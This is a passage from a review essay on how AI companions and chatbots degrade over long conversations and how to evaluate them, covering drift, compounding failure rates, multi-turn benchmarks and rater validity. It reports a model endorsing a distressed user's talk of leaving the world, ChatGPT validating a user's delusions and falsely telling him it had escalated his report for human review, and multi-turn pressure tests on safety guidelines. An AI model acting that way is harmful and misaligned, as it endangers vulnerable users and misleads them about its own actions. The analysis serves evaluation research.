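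Ko and Geiping describe a possible example of this amplification. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. Amplification is one proposed explanation, but the phenomenon remains poorly understood. Two copies of one model also share the same leanings, while a model and a lonely person may not.

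The evidence of a loop in conversations with people is weak. Johnson and Huo's link between the user's latest message and the model's next reply is correlational and covers only half the loop. Testing the other half would require changing the model's replies and seeing whether the person's messages change as a result, which none of these studies did.

### Moving away from the assistant character

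Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in models' internal activity. They had three open models play hundreds of characters, from consultant to ghost, and recorded each model's average activity in each role. For each model, they then subtracted the average across all the characters from its activity when answering as an ordinary assistant. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and the model's position along it is a single number that indicates how assistant-like its current state is.

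Simulated users then talked to the models for up to 15 turns. The models stayed within the assistant's normal range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. They had no system prompt in these conversations, so a loss of attention to it can't explain the drift.

Llama 3.3 70B, which had stayed stable after the coding session, was one of the three. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to it and withdrew from other people. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. A model's stability in coding sessions is poor evidence of how it will behave as a companion.

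Lu and colleagues also showed that changing a model's internal state changes its behaviour. Pushing the state away from the assistant end made the model more likely to take on other identities. In two of the models, limiting how far the state could move cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character. When they replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages and this limit in place, Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested seeking contact with other people. These results don't explain what moved the state in the first place, so they are better seen as a description of what happens inside the model than as an alternative to the other explanations.

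The researchers found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Practical questions kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. In one case, a model that began by playing a dishonest information broker gradually returned to normal as the questions became more ordinary.

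This suggests that some apparent drift is a response to the present message. Replies change as the conversation becomes more personal, but they would have changed almost as much if the conversation had started at that point. Lu and colleagues caution that each user message depends on what came before. The experiment with planned self-disclosure is also evidence against this explanation, since earlier confessions kept affecting replies after the conversation had turned shallow again. Both studies used simulated users. The three models in Lu and colleagues' experiments were also much less capable than the best available and did no step-by-step reasoning.

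### Does drift level off?

If errors feed on earlier errors, drift ought to get worse for as long as the conversation lasts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it doesn't. They gave the same conversation history to a test model and to GPT-4.1, which served as a model of good behaviour, and compared the probabilities that each assigned to the possible next tokens. Their measure of drift at turn $t$ is

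$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t),$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the test model's probabilities $q_t$ from GPT-4.1's probabilities $p_t$. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ.

In one task, three models had to keep rewriting a passage in exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while new requests pushed them to be chattier or to add a personal anecdote. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. In both tasks the divergence went up and down from turn to turn without growing steadily. To look for a force pulling it back, the researchers fitted a line to the changes,

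$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is noise. If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values to rise, and the divergence should hover around $D^* = -a/b$. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, which puts the stable level at about 14.8.

The lack of growth is a real finding, but the restoring force is doubtful. If the divergence were random scatter around a fixed average, with no connection between one turn and the next, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, because most values are lower. The fitted slope would then be about −1. The slope for Llama 3.1 70B is almost exactly −1, so these figures are no evidence that anything pulls the model back.

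The level of divergence is also hard to interpret, because Llama and GPT-4.1 are different models and would disagree on the first turn, before any drift could occur. A high, steady divergence could therefore mean that a model drifted early and then stopped, or that it never drifted. A steady average can also hide a lapse that matters. In one example with a limit of 130 words, a smaller Llama model wrote 118 words, then 170, then 160, and returned to the limit only after a reminder. The rewriting task lasted just eight turns, and Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and that a different reference model could give different estimates.

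Safety limits may not erode steadily either. In a pilot of 15 conversations with three recent models, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found no steady weakening under persistent pressure, and most of the failures came at the very start.

Ko and Geiping's debates illustrate levelling off more vividly. Each model's debates with itself began in much the same place and then moved to a region characteristic of that model. The same happened when the researchers removed the opposing roles and when they repeated some of the debates. However, they measured where each debate ended up at its last turn, so some models might have kept moving in a longer debate.

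Even when drift levels off, the model may have settled into bad behavior. If an AI companion starts to lecture in its third reply and keeps lecturing at the same length for the next hour, it has stopped drifting, but the lectures are still a problem for the user.

### Steady, levelling off, sudden or absent

Behaviour can also stay acceptable for a while and then change abruptly. Johnson and Huo propose a mathematical account of how this could happen. They summarise the model's internal state as a vector $C$, and use sample phrases to locate a region of desirable content, $B$, and one of undesirable content, $D$ (not the divergence of the previous study). The quantity they watch is

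$$x = C \cdot (D - B).$$

When $x$ is positive, the state is closer to the undesirable content $D$, so the model produces that next. When $x$ is negative, the output starts out acceptable. It stays acceptable if each sentence moves the state away from $D$, but if each one moves the state a little towards $D$, the output switches to undesirable content after several sentences.

Their formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. But the seven models tested were small and old, with at most 12 billion parameters and no training as chat assistants, and the switches happened within a single response. It is uncertain whether a companion's behaviour over an hour of conversation follows the same rule. The account does show how a gradual change inside a model could alter its behaviour suddenly, without warning in its earlier replies.

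The evidence therefore supports more than one pattern of drift. Li and colleagues saw a decline over eight rounds, while in the coding sessions models shifted early and then held steady. Some models barely drifted. The pattern a tester finds depends on the model and the kind of conversation, as seen with Llama 3.3 70B.

Averaging can make gradual and sudden declines look alike. Suppose two sets of ten conversations all start with a score of 4 out of 5. In the first set, every conversation loses 0.2 points per turn for ten turns. In the second, one conversation drops from 4 to 2 at each turn and stays there, until all ten have dropped. In both sets, the average falls by 0.2 per turn and ends at 2. So we can't tell from the downward slope in the small-talk study whether most conversations got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

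A test that compares only the first and last replies has a similar problem, because it can't show when the change took place. Without the timing, the tester can't tell what the result implies for a longer conversation. If the decline is steady, doubling the number of turns will roughly double it. If the model shifts early and then holds, a short test will find the final level, and the tester then has to judge whether that level is good enough. If the change is sudden, fifteen good replies are weak evidence that the sixteenth will be good, and the tester needs many long conversations to learn how often the change occurs.

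To distinguish these cases, a test has to score each conversation at many points and keep the results separate before averaging them. It also needs a control, such as the filler text in the coding study or the user's last message sent without the earlier conversation. Without this control, a model that has drifted will look the same as one that would have given the same bad reply on the first turn.

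## Why do tests of single replies miss these failures?

Single-turn tests are inexpensive enough to run on thousands of prompts. The result is usually a rate, such as 99% of replies being acceptable. But someone who talks to a companion for an hour may receive fifty replies, each building on the ones before, so the rate can be a poor guide to how the conversation will go.

### Small failure rates add up

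Suppose each reply has a probability $p$ of being unacceptable, and that replies fail independently of one another. The chance that a conversation of $n$ replies contains no bad one is then

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 50$, this comes to 0.605. A model that passes 99% of single-reply tests would complete only about 60% of fifty-reply conversations without a bad reply. To reach 95%, it would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per reply.

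The 99% was correct and anyone can do the conversion, so this is not really a fault in the test. It does mean more testing, because ruling out rare failures takes large samples. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ replies can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is under 0.1% takes some 3,000 replies without a failure.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. In the harmful chats that Johnson and Huo studied, bad replies were more likely when more of the earlier conversation had been bad. Suppose that 1% of replies are still bad, but they always come in groups of ten within the same conversation. Then 95% of fifty-reply conversations are clean, compared with 60% if replies were independent, but the other 5% each contain ten bad replies. The rate is 1% in both cases, so it can't show which one a distressed user is likely to face.

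### When the risk rises

The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout. A single-turn test measures only the first reply, so if later replies are riskier, the test is measuring the wrong quantity. When reply $i$ has its own failure probability $p_i$, the chance of a clean conversation is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The table compares three imaginary models. In the last column, the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each reply, reaching 1% at the tenth reply and 5% at the fiftieth.

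| Replies in the conversation | Clean if risk is always 1% | Clean if risk is always 0.1% | Clean if risk rises from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| 25 | 77.8% | 97.5% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% | 27.3% |

Testing only first replies cannot distinguish the last two models, however many replies are tested. A tester would predict that 95% of fifty-reply conversations will be clean, but for the model with rising risk only 27% are. A short multi-turn test could mislead too. After ten replies, the model with rising risk still looks better than the one with a constant 1% failure rate. The two are equal at about nineteen replies, and by fifty the model with rising risk is much worse.

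In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI can see the conversations and had little to gain from saying this, so its statement is good evidence that the problem was real. But the company gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how common such lapses were, or whether the risk rose gradually or suddenly.

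In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company did not give the starting levels. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and a user in crisis would be much safer with a model that responds safely 90% of the time than with one that does so 30% of the time.

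Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, published separate scores for each turn. They tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations. In each conversation, a scripted user tries over three turns to get the model to break a guideline of the Japan Medical Association. Two model judges scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score was about 9.5 on the first turn, 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

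The researchers interpret the drop in scores as an erosion of safety over the conversation, but the prompts also became more harmful. In their example, the user begins with a harmless academic question, moves on to a creative framing and ends with an explicitly harmful request. Even a model with no memory of the earlier turns would probably score lowest on the last one. The study lacks a control in which the model receives the third prompt on its own. A score of 5.5 on that control would mean that the earlier turns had made no difference, and a score of 9 would mean that they had lowered the score by 3.5 points.

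Liu and colleagues did something similar while building the test. They kept only harmful questions that at least two of five models refused when asked directly. But up to three of the five may have answered any given question, and the later scripts used reworded versions, so this filter doesn't replace the missing comparison.

Individual models also differed widely from the median. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 on all three turns, while several models specialised for medicine fell below 4 by the third. Three turns of pressure therefore had little effect on the strongest commercial models, but the conversations OpenAI was describing were far longer.

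### Failures that no reply contains

Some conversations fail without containing a bad reply. If a companion asks a care-home resident five times in an hour how she slept, she will conclude that it isn't listening, even though each question is polite and would be fine on its own. Judged separately, each question has a failure probability of zero, so the formula predicts that no conversations will fail.

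Imbalance is also hard to see in a single reply. An 80-word reply to an 8-word message may be welcome if the resident asked for a story, but after fifty such exchanges the model has written 4,000 words to her 400. A system can also slip into a different role. A robot for practising small talk could become a substitute friend through a long series of remarks that would each be fine from a friendly trainer. A failure can also be an omission. If a support chatbot gives fifty replies without suggesting that the user talk to another person, it has probably let the user down, but nobody could say which reply should have included the suggestion.

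If a marker scores fifty replies in isolation, shuffling them or replacing one with a copy of another that scored equally well doesn't change the average. The average therefore can't show repetition or a gradual change of role. A marker who reads each reply together with the earlier conversation could mark down the fifth question about sleep, so the problem is judging replies in isolation more than scoring them one at a time.

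Tests of single replies can miss flattery, because most people enjoy a compliment and a single one does little harm. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and reports its explanation that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

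The right score for a reply can also depend on what came before it. OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 post that a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something very different after signs of distress. Suppose a user asks for help writing a note about who should take their dog. Helping is kind if the user is moving abroad, but a serious mistake if they have spent the past hour saying that everyone would be better off without them. A test that gives the reply one fixed score will be wrong about one of these conversations.

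### One instruction, several messages

An experiment on tasks with checkable answers shows how a reasonable reply can damage a later one. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing single-turn tests into pieces. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, later named the study one of its outstanding papers.

One of the instructions was a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. Eight melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready. Later messages mention the sister, the 20 per hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. Before the last message, three hours looks like a complete answer, and it is correct given the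 earlier messages.

A simulated user held all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn. It chose whichever piece suited the conversation and reworded it lightly. Whenever the tested model proposed an answer, the software extracted and scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. The researchers did not tell the models that information would arrive gradually. They tested 15 models and ran each conversation ten times, for a total of over 200,000 conversations.

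As a control, they also sent all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The caption and summary scores use different scales from the rest, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
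| Calling other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solving maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captioning a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, the bulleted list preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording can't explain the drop. The paper's headline result is a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative loss of 28%. Elsewhere it reports an average loss of 39%, based on each model's drop relative to its own single-message score. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, but every model scored lower on every task.

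Laban and colleagues then asked whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. For each instruction they took the set $S$ of scores from the ten runs and defined aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. A pupil who scores 95 on good days and 70 on bad ones has an aptitude of 95 and an unreliability of 25. If the bad days drop to 30, aptitude stays at 95 but unreliability rises to 65.

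Splitting the instructions lowered the models' aptitude by only 16% on average but more than doubled their unreliability, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. The models could often still solve the problem, but not dependably, so a tester who runs each conversation once may see only a good run.

The number of turns was not the main cause. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to hurt performance, and splitting it further did not make it much worse. The same two models showed no meaningful drop on a translation task where each message added two sentences. Each new pair of sentences could be translated on its own, whereas a new fact about the snowballs changes the whole answer.

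The most informative variation added a final message that restated every piece. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one fresh message, but 76.6 when the restatement came at the end of a conversation. The model had the same information both times, so the earlier exchange must have lowered the score. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their own previous attempts. This fits the idea from the research on drift that a model's earlier replies shape its later ones. A test of single replies would overlook this problem, since "three hours" was a sensible reply when the model gave it.

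The set-up favoured the models in some ways. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that a conversation received the score of its best answer, so a model had several chances instead of one. They expect real conversations to go worse, but that isn't certain, because the simulated user was designed to supply the next piece, while a real person might say that an answer was wrong.

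The experiment measured task success, not social quality. A model that sticks to "three hours" could plausibly also stick to its first guess about someone's mood, but an arithmetic problem about snowballs can't establish that.

### Have newer models caught up?

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026), by two of the same researchers and a third, includes a condition similar to the original experiment. A simulated user leaves out part of the request and adds it over two further messages. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99% to 96% on maths problems from the collection used in the earlier study, and from 80% to 76% on database queries. On web research it fell much further, from 65% to 46%, though that figure is imprecise because there were only 100 questions.

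The other conditions, in which the user corrected an earlier detail or finished one task and moved on to a related one, were harder. With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5 scored 80.5% on maths and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 82%. Switching tasks lowered maths scores the most.

Restating the user's full request at every turn helped GPT-5.5 but did not fully restore its performance. On database queries after a change of task, its score rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single message. So the earlier conversation can interfere even with a newer model and a clear current request.

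Training can remove much of the original weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on such conversations and raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. The results on maths suggest that leading models have also become much better at waiting for missing information. They still have more trouble when people change their minds or move on to something else, which people often do in ordinary conversation.

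### When checks on single messages would have worked

The case of Allan Brooks complicates the argument against judging messages one at a time. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent around 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He broke free of these beliefs after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

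Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He ran some of the messages through classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI had built them with the MIT Media Lab and released them in March 2025, two months before the episode. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special.

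So the warning signs were visible in individual messages. One agreeable reply means little, but a program could have counted them. Suppose that the classifier flags 30% of replies in ordinary conversations, and that an alarm goes off when it flags at least 15 of the last 20. If the flags are independent, the alarm would go off by chance in about one in 23,000 sets of 20 replies. If the classifier flagged 85% of replies, the alarm would go off in about 93% of sets.

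The 30% is invented, though, and the conclusion depends heavily on the real figure. If the classifier also flagged 80% of the replies in harmless chats, a high count would be weak evidence of a problem. Flags in real conversations also cluster, for instance when someone is celebrating good news, so this calculation underestimates false alarms. Adler's figures come from one sample of one conversation that he already knew had gone wrong.

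It is also unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations. Adler applied them afterwards, and Futurism noted that the company had not said it was using them. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The transcript therefore shows that existing tools could have produced warnings and that nothing added them up or acted on them in time, but it doesn't show that OpenAI saw the warnings and ignored them.

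A single-turn test could have caught another failure in the transcript. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI, and later that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT had no ability to do this, as the company confirmed to Adler. A tester could check for this by asking a model to report a conversation and reading its reply.

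Detection would have achieved little without someone to respond. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He objected that this was a serious report of harm and asked for it to go to the safety or legal team. The next message explained in general terms why chatbots make mistakes.

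## Who should judge a conversation, and when?

A tester with the full transcript of a long conversation still needs someone to judge whether it went well. That could be the participant, either right afterwards or a month later, or a stranger who reads the transcript. Their answers may differ even if they are all honest and careful, so the tester first has to decide what the score should measure.

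### Turning "good company" into a score

In social science, a construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of language models as constructs, and being good company is also a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is said to measure. The length of a chat probably has low construct validity as a measure of good company, because people also talk for a long time when they are confused or can't get a straight answer.

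For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity. About 81% scored at least part of the test by exact match with a set answer, while 13% used human ratings. Exact matching works for the number of hours Jay needs to make his snowballs, but Alex's question about how a robot would spend the weekend has no set answer.

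Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI face the same problem as social scientists who measure ideology or democracy. They adapt a framework with four levels. The first is the background concept, everything people might mean by a term. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition with a set of indicators, which are things they can observe and then count or rate. They then build instruments, such as questionnaires or instructions for raters, and use them to take measurements.

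"Good company" is a background concept. For a care-home robot, one possible definition would break it down like this:

| Component | Indicator | Who can supply it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling at ease | The resident's answer to "Did you feel comfortable?" | The resident | During the chat or just after |
| Being listened to | Number of questions the robot asks that she has already answered | Anyone with the transcript | Any time afterwards |
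| Wanting the company again | Whether she starts another chat that week | The robot's log | Days later |
| Keeping other company | How often she sees friends and family | The resident or staff | Weeks later |

Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the instruments so that people without technical training can also debate the definition. A nurse who knows nothing about machine learning may have good reasons for adding a row to this table.

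Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe how to get such definitions from the people who will use a system or live with its effects. In their example, a railway operator wants to screen job applicants with AI. The evaluators turn the question "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" into the construct of productivity, and a worry that employees will depend on the tool and lose their skills into over-reliance. They also note which constructs they can measure from the system's outputs and which require watching the system in use. For the care-home robot, a transcript would show the repeated questions but not whether the resident sees less of her friends.

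Once there are data, two checks help show whether they support the definition. Different indicators of the same component should rise and fall together (convergent validity), while indicators of different components should not correlate too closely (discriminant validity). If a resident always gives the same score for comfort, humour and attentiveness, the questionnaire is probably recording one general impression three times.

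### The participant and the stranger

Strangers' ratings often fail the check for discriminant validity. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rate each conversation on 18 qualities from the film seeker's point of view (*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*). Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the recommender again were so strongly correlated that the researchers describe a halo effect, meaning that one overall impression influenced all the answers.

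Ratings of rapport and humanness stayed more distinct, but raters agreed about these qualities least. Müller and colleagues measured reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the conversations rather than from the raters' habits or chance. The reliability of a single rater was 0.30 for satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness. If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

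$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

A tester would need about 7 raters for satisfaction, 17 for rapport and 22 for humanness to reach a reliability of 0.75, the researchers' threshold for good reliability. Hiring 17 people to read every transcript would be expensive, and they could all agree and still be wrong about what the participant felt. The study compared strangers' ratings only with one another, so it can't show how often strangers agree but misjudge the participant's feelings.

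*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used the participants' own judgements as the standard. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with language models on assigned topics such as money, friends and politics. Afterwards, they answered yes-or-no questions about what each of the model's replies did. They also said what they would have preferred the model to do. The study then tested how well eleven models could predict these answers from the conversations.

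All eleven models were at least 83% accurate about what a reply had done, but each was less accurate about what the participant would have preferred, scoring between 77% and 83%. Predicting which of two alternative replies the participant liked better was harder still. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models had a slight tendency to rank the replies in the opposite order from the participant.

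The readers in this study were models, and human readers might do better. Each participant had also written one of the competing replies and was likely to favour it, so the comparison partly tested whether a model could spot the participant's own reply. Still, the results suggest that readers can tell what happened in a conversation more easily than what the participant wanted from it.

*NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, a 2026 study of interactive stories, proposes a reason for this gap. Human ratings in the study differed most from those of model judges on the user's experience. The paper suggests that a plot twist means more to a player who helped cause it than to a judge who reads the transcript. The same could be true of a joke that a resident and a robot have built up over an hour.

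Strangers can still be useful if researchers check their ratings against those of participants. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), 46 students held 400 conversations of at least 30 messages each with four chatbots, then rated the conversations. Paid workers later judged the transcripts in several ways. In the paper's new method, ABC-Eval, they marked whether each of the chatbot's messages showed particular behaviours, such as ignoring the user, contradicting an earlier statement or responding with empathy, rather than scoring quality.

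The workers agreed more about most of these behaviours than about ratings from 1 to 5. Together, the behaviours also predicted the students' own ratings better than the other methods did. Empathy, relevance and consistency were closely related to how much the students liked a conversation, while the chatbot's use of factual knowledge was a poor predictor. This fits the failures in small talk, where more information did not make a model better to talk to. But the chatbots dated from 2021 and contradicted or repeated themselves fairly often. Other behaviours may matter more now that models make fewer such mistakes.

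### When raters disagree

Two people can disagree about whether a conversation was warm without either being wrong, and such disagreement is common. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators judged which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, or whether there was little difference. The annotators agreed with each other 47% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19, which is not far above chance. They agreed with model judges more often (59%). A model judge can therefore agree with human raters about as often as they agree with one another, but its judgments may not reflect what the user felt.

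Raters can disagree for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If some raters are careless, adding more raters helps their errors cancel out. If some are stricter than others, the tester can compare each score with that rater's own average. If the instructions are vague, clearer definitions should help, which may partly explain why workers agreed more when using ABC-Eval. But if raters want different things from a conversation, their disagreement reflects real differences between people, and averaging the scores hides those differences.

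Suppose five people rate one companion 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3.4, but the first delights three people and puts off two, while the second leaves everyone lukewarm. A care home that could offer residents a choice of companion would want to know about this difference. To find out whether the split reflects taste or carelessness, the tester can ask the same people to rate the same conversations again a week later. People with settled tastes will give similar ratings both times, whereas careless raters often won't.

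### Rating each reply or the whole conversation

Participants can rate every reply as it arrives or give one rating at the end. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared these approaches by using them to tell the chatbot BlenderBot apart from three other versions of it. One could write shorter replies, one was much smaller, and one had no special training on dialogue. People either rated one chatbot at a time or chose between two. The person and the chatbot each wrote six messages per conversation.

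The table shows how often the full BlenderBot beat each version when the question was which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation.

| Version compared with BlenderBot | Choose between replies at each turn | Choose between whole conversations | Rate each reply | Rate the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
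| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Choosing at each turn was by far the best way to show that the version without dialogue training was worse. Its replies often made little sense in context, which Smith and colleagues suggest is obvious during the conversation but easier to miss when reading it all later. Judging whole conversations worked slightly better for the smaller model, whose weaknesses were more subtle. The researchers concluded that no method was best overall.

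They preferred methods that gave BlenderBot a higher win rate, which assumes that BlenderBot really was better than the versions it was compared with. This is reasonable for the version without dialogue training, but less so for the one with shorter replies. The volunteers in the small-talk study would probably have welcomed a chatbot that wrote less. Without an independent standard, a higher win rate may mean that a method is more sensitive, or that it favours long replies.

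When people rated one chatbot at a time, they scored each reply and then the whole conversation. The final rating was more strongly related to their scores for later replies than to those for earlier ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that people remember the latest messages best. Another possibility is that the first messages were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot. In either case, a plain average of the reply scores would not reproduce the participant's overall judgement, because it weights early and late replies equally.

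### Can a person have a working alliance with a model?

Psychotherapists have long measured the relationship between two people in a conversation. A standard tool is the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire that Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published in 1989. Its three parts measure whether client and therapist agree on the goals of therapy, whether they agree on the tasks that will get them there, and how strong their bond is. The client rates statements about each, and the therapist can fill in a matching form. A mismatch between the two forms is also useful information, for example when the client thinks they agree on the goals and the therapist doesn't.

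Researchers have also given the questionnaire to chatbot users. In 2021, a team at the company that makes the therapy chatbot Woebot reported that users' scores for the bond were comparable to published scores for human therapists.

The parts about goals and tasks make reasonable sense when one party is a model. Someone practising small talk can say whether the robot is working on the skill they came to learn, and an outsider can check the transcript. The part about the bond is more doubtful because some of its statements are about mutual feeling, such as whether the therapist likes the client. A user can report believing that a chatbot likes them, but a developer could strengthen that belief by having the chatbot say it missed them. A model could fill in the therapist's form, but there is no established link between its answers and how it treats the user.

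*Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) appears to use a language model for the human side as well. After a conversation, the party who raised a problem scores its partner from 1 to 5 on feeling understood, emotional safety, willingness to continue and satisfaction with the relationship. These questions suit a person, but when a prompted model answers them, the scores are predictions of how a person might feel and need to be checked against real people.

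A strong bond can also be a bad sign. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, count a remark such as "you understand me better than anyone" as evidence of moderate attachment, the second-highest level on their scale, because the AI may be replacing other relationships. The same remark would earn a companion full marks on a measure of whether people feel understood. A companion's relationship score therefore needs a second measure, such as the resident's contact with other people.

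### What people remember

Participants can best tell us how a conversation felt, but they don't weigh every moment equally when they remember it. In a 1993 study, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked volunteers to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it involved more discomfort in total.

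The peak-end rule is a summary of this and similar results. People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and they give little weight to how long it lasted. In its simplest form,

$$\text{remembered discomfort} \approx \frac{\text{peak} + \text{end}}{2}.$$

Suppose someone's discomfort over four replies is 2, 8, 8 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The rule predicts a remembered discomfort of 8. If two milder replies follow, at 5 and 4, the total discomfort rises from 26 to 35, but the prediction falls to 6.

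Smith and colleagues' result fits the rule's emphasis on the end, but they did not test whether the peak also matters. If the rule holds for conversations with a companion, a robot that lectures for an hour and finishes with a compliment could leave a better memory than one that is pleasant throughout and stops abruptly. A final rating alone would then favor the robot that was worse to talk to. The memory still matters, though, because the resident will rely on it when she decides whether to talk to the robot tomorrow.

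### Liking advice that makes things worse

The conflict between immediate and later judgements is sharper when a conversation affects what someone does next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were to blame for a conflict, and whom the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the 11 models tested told these people they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

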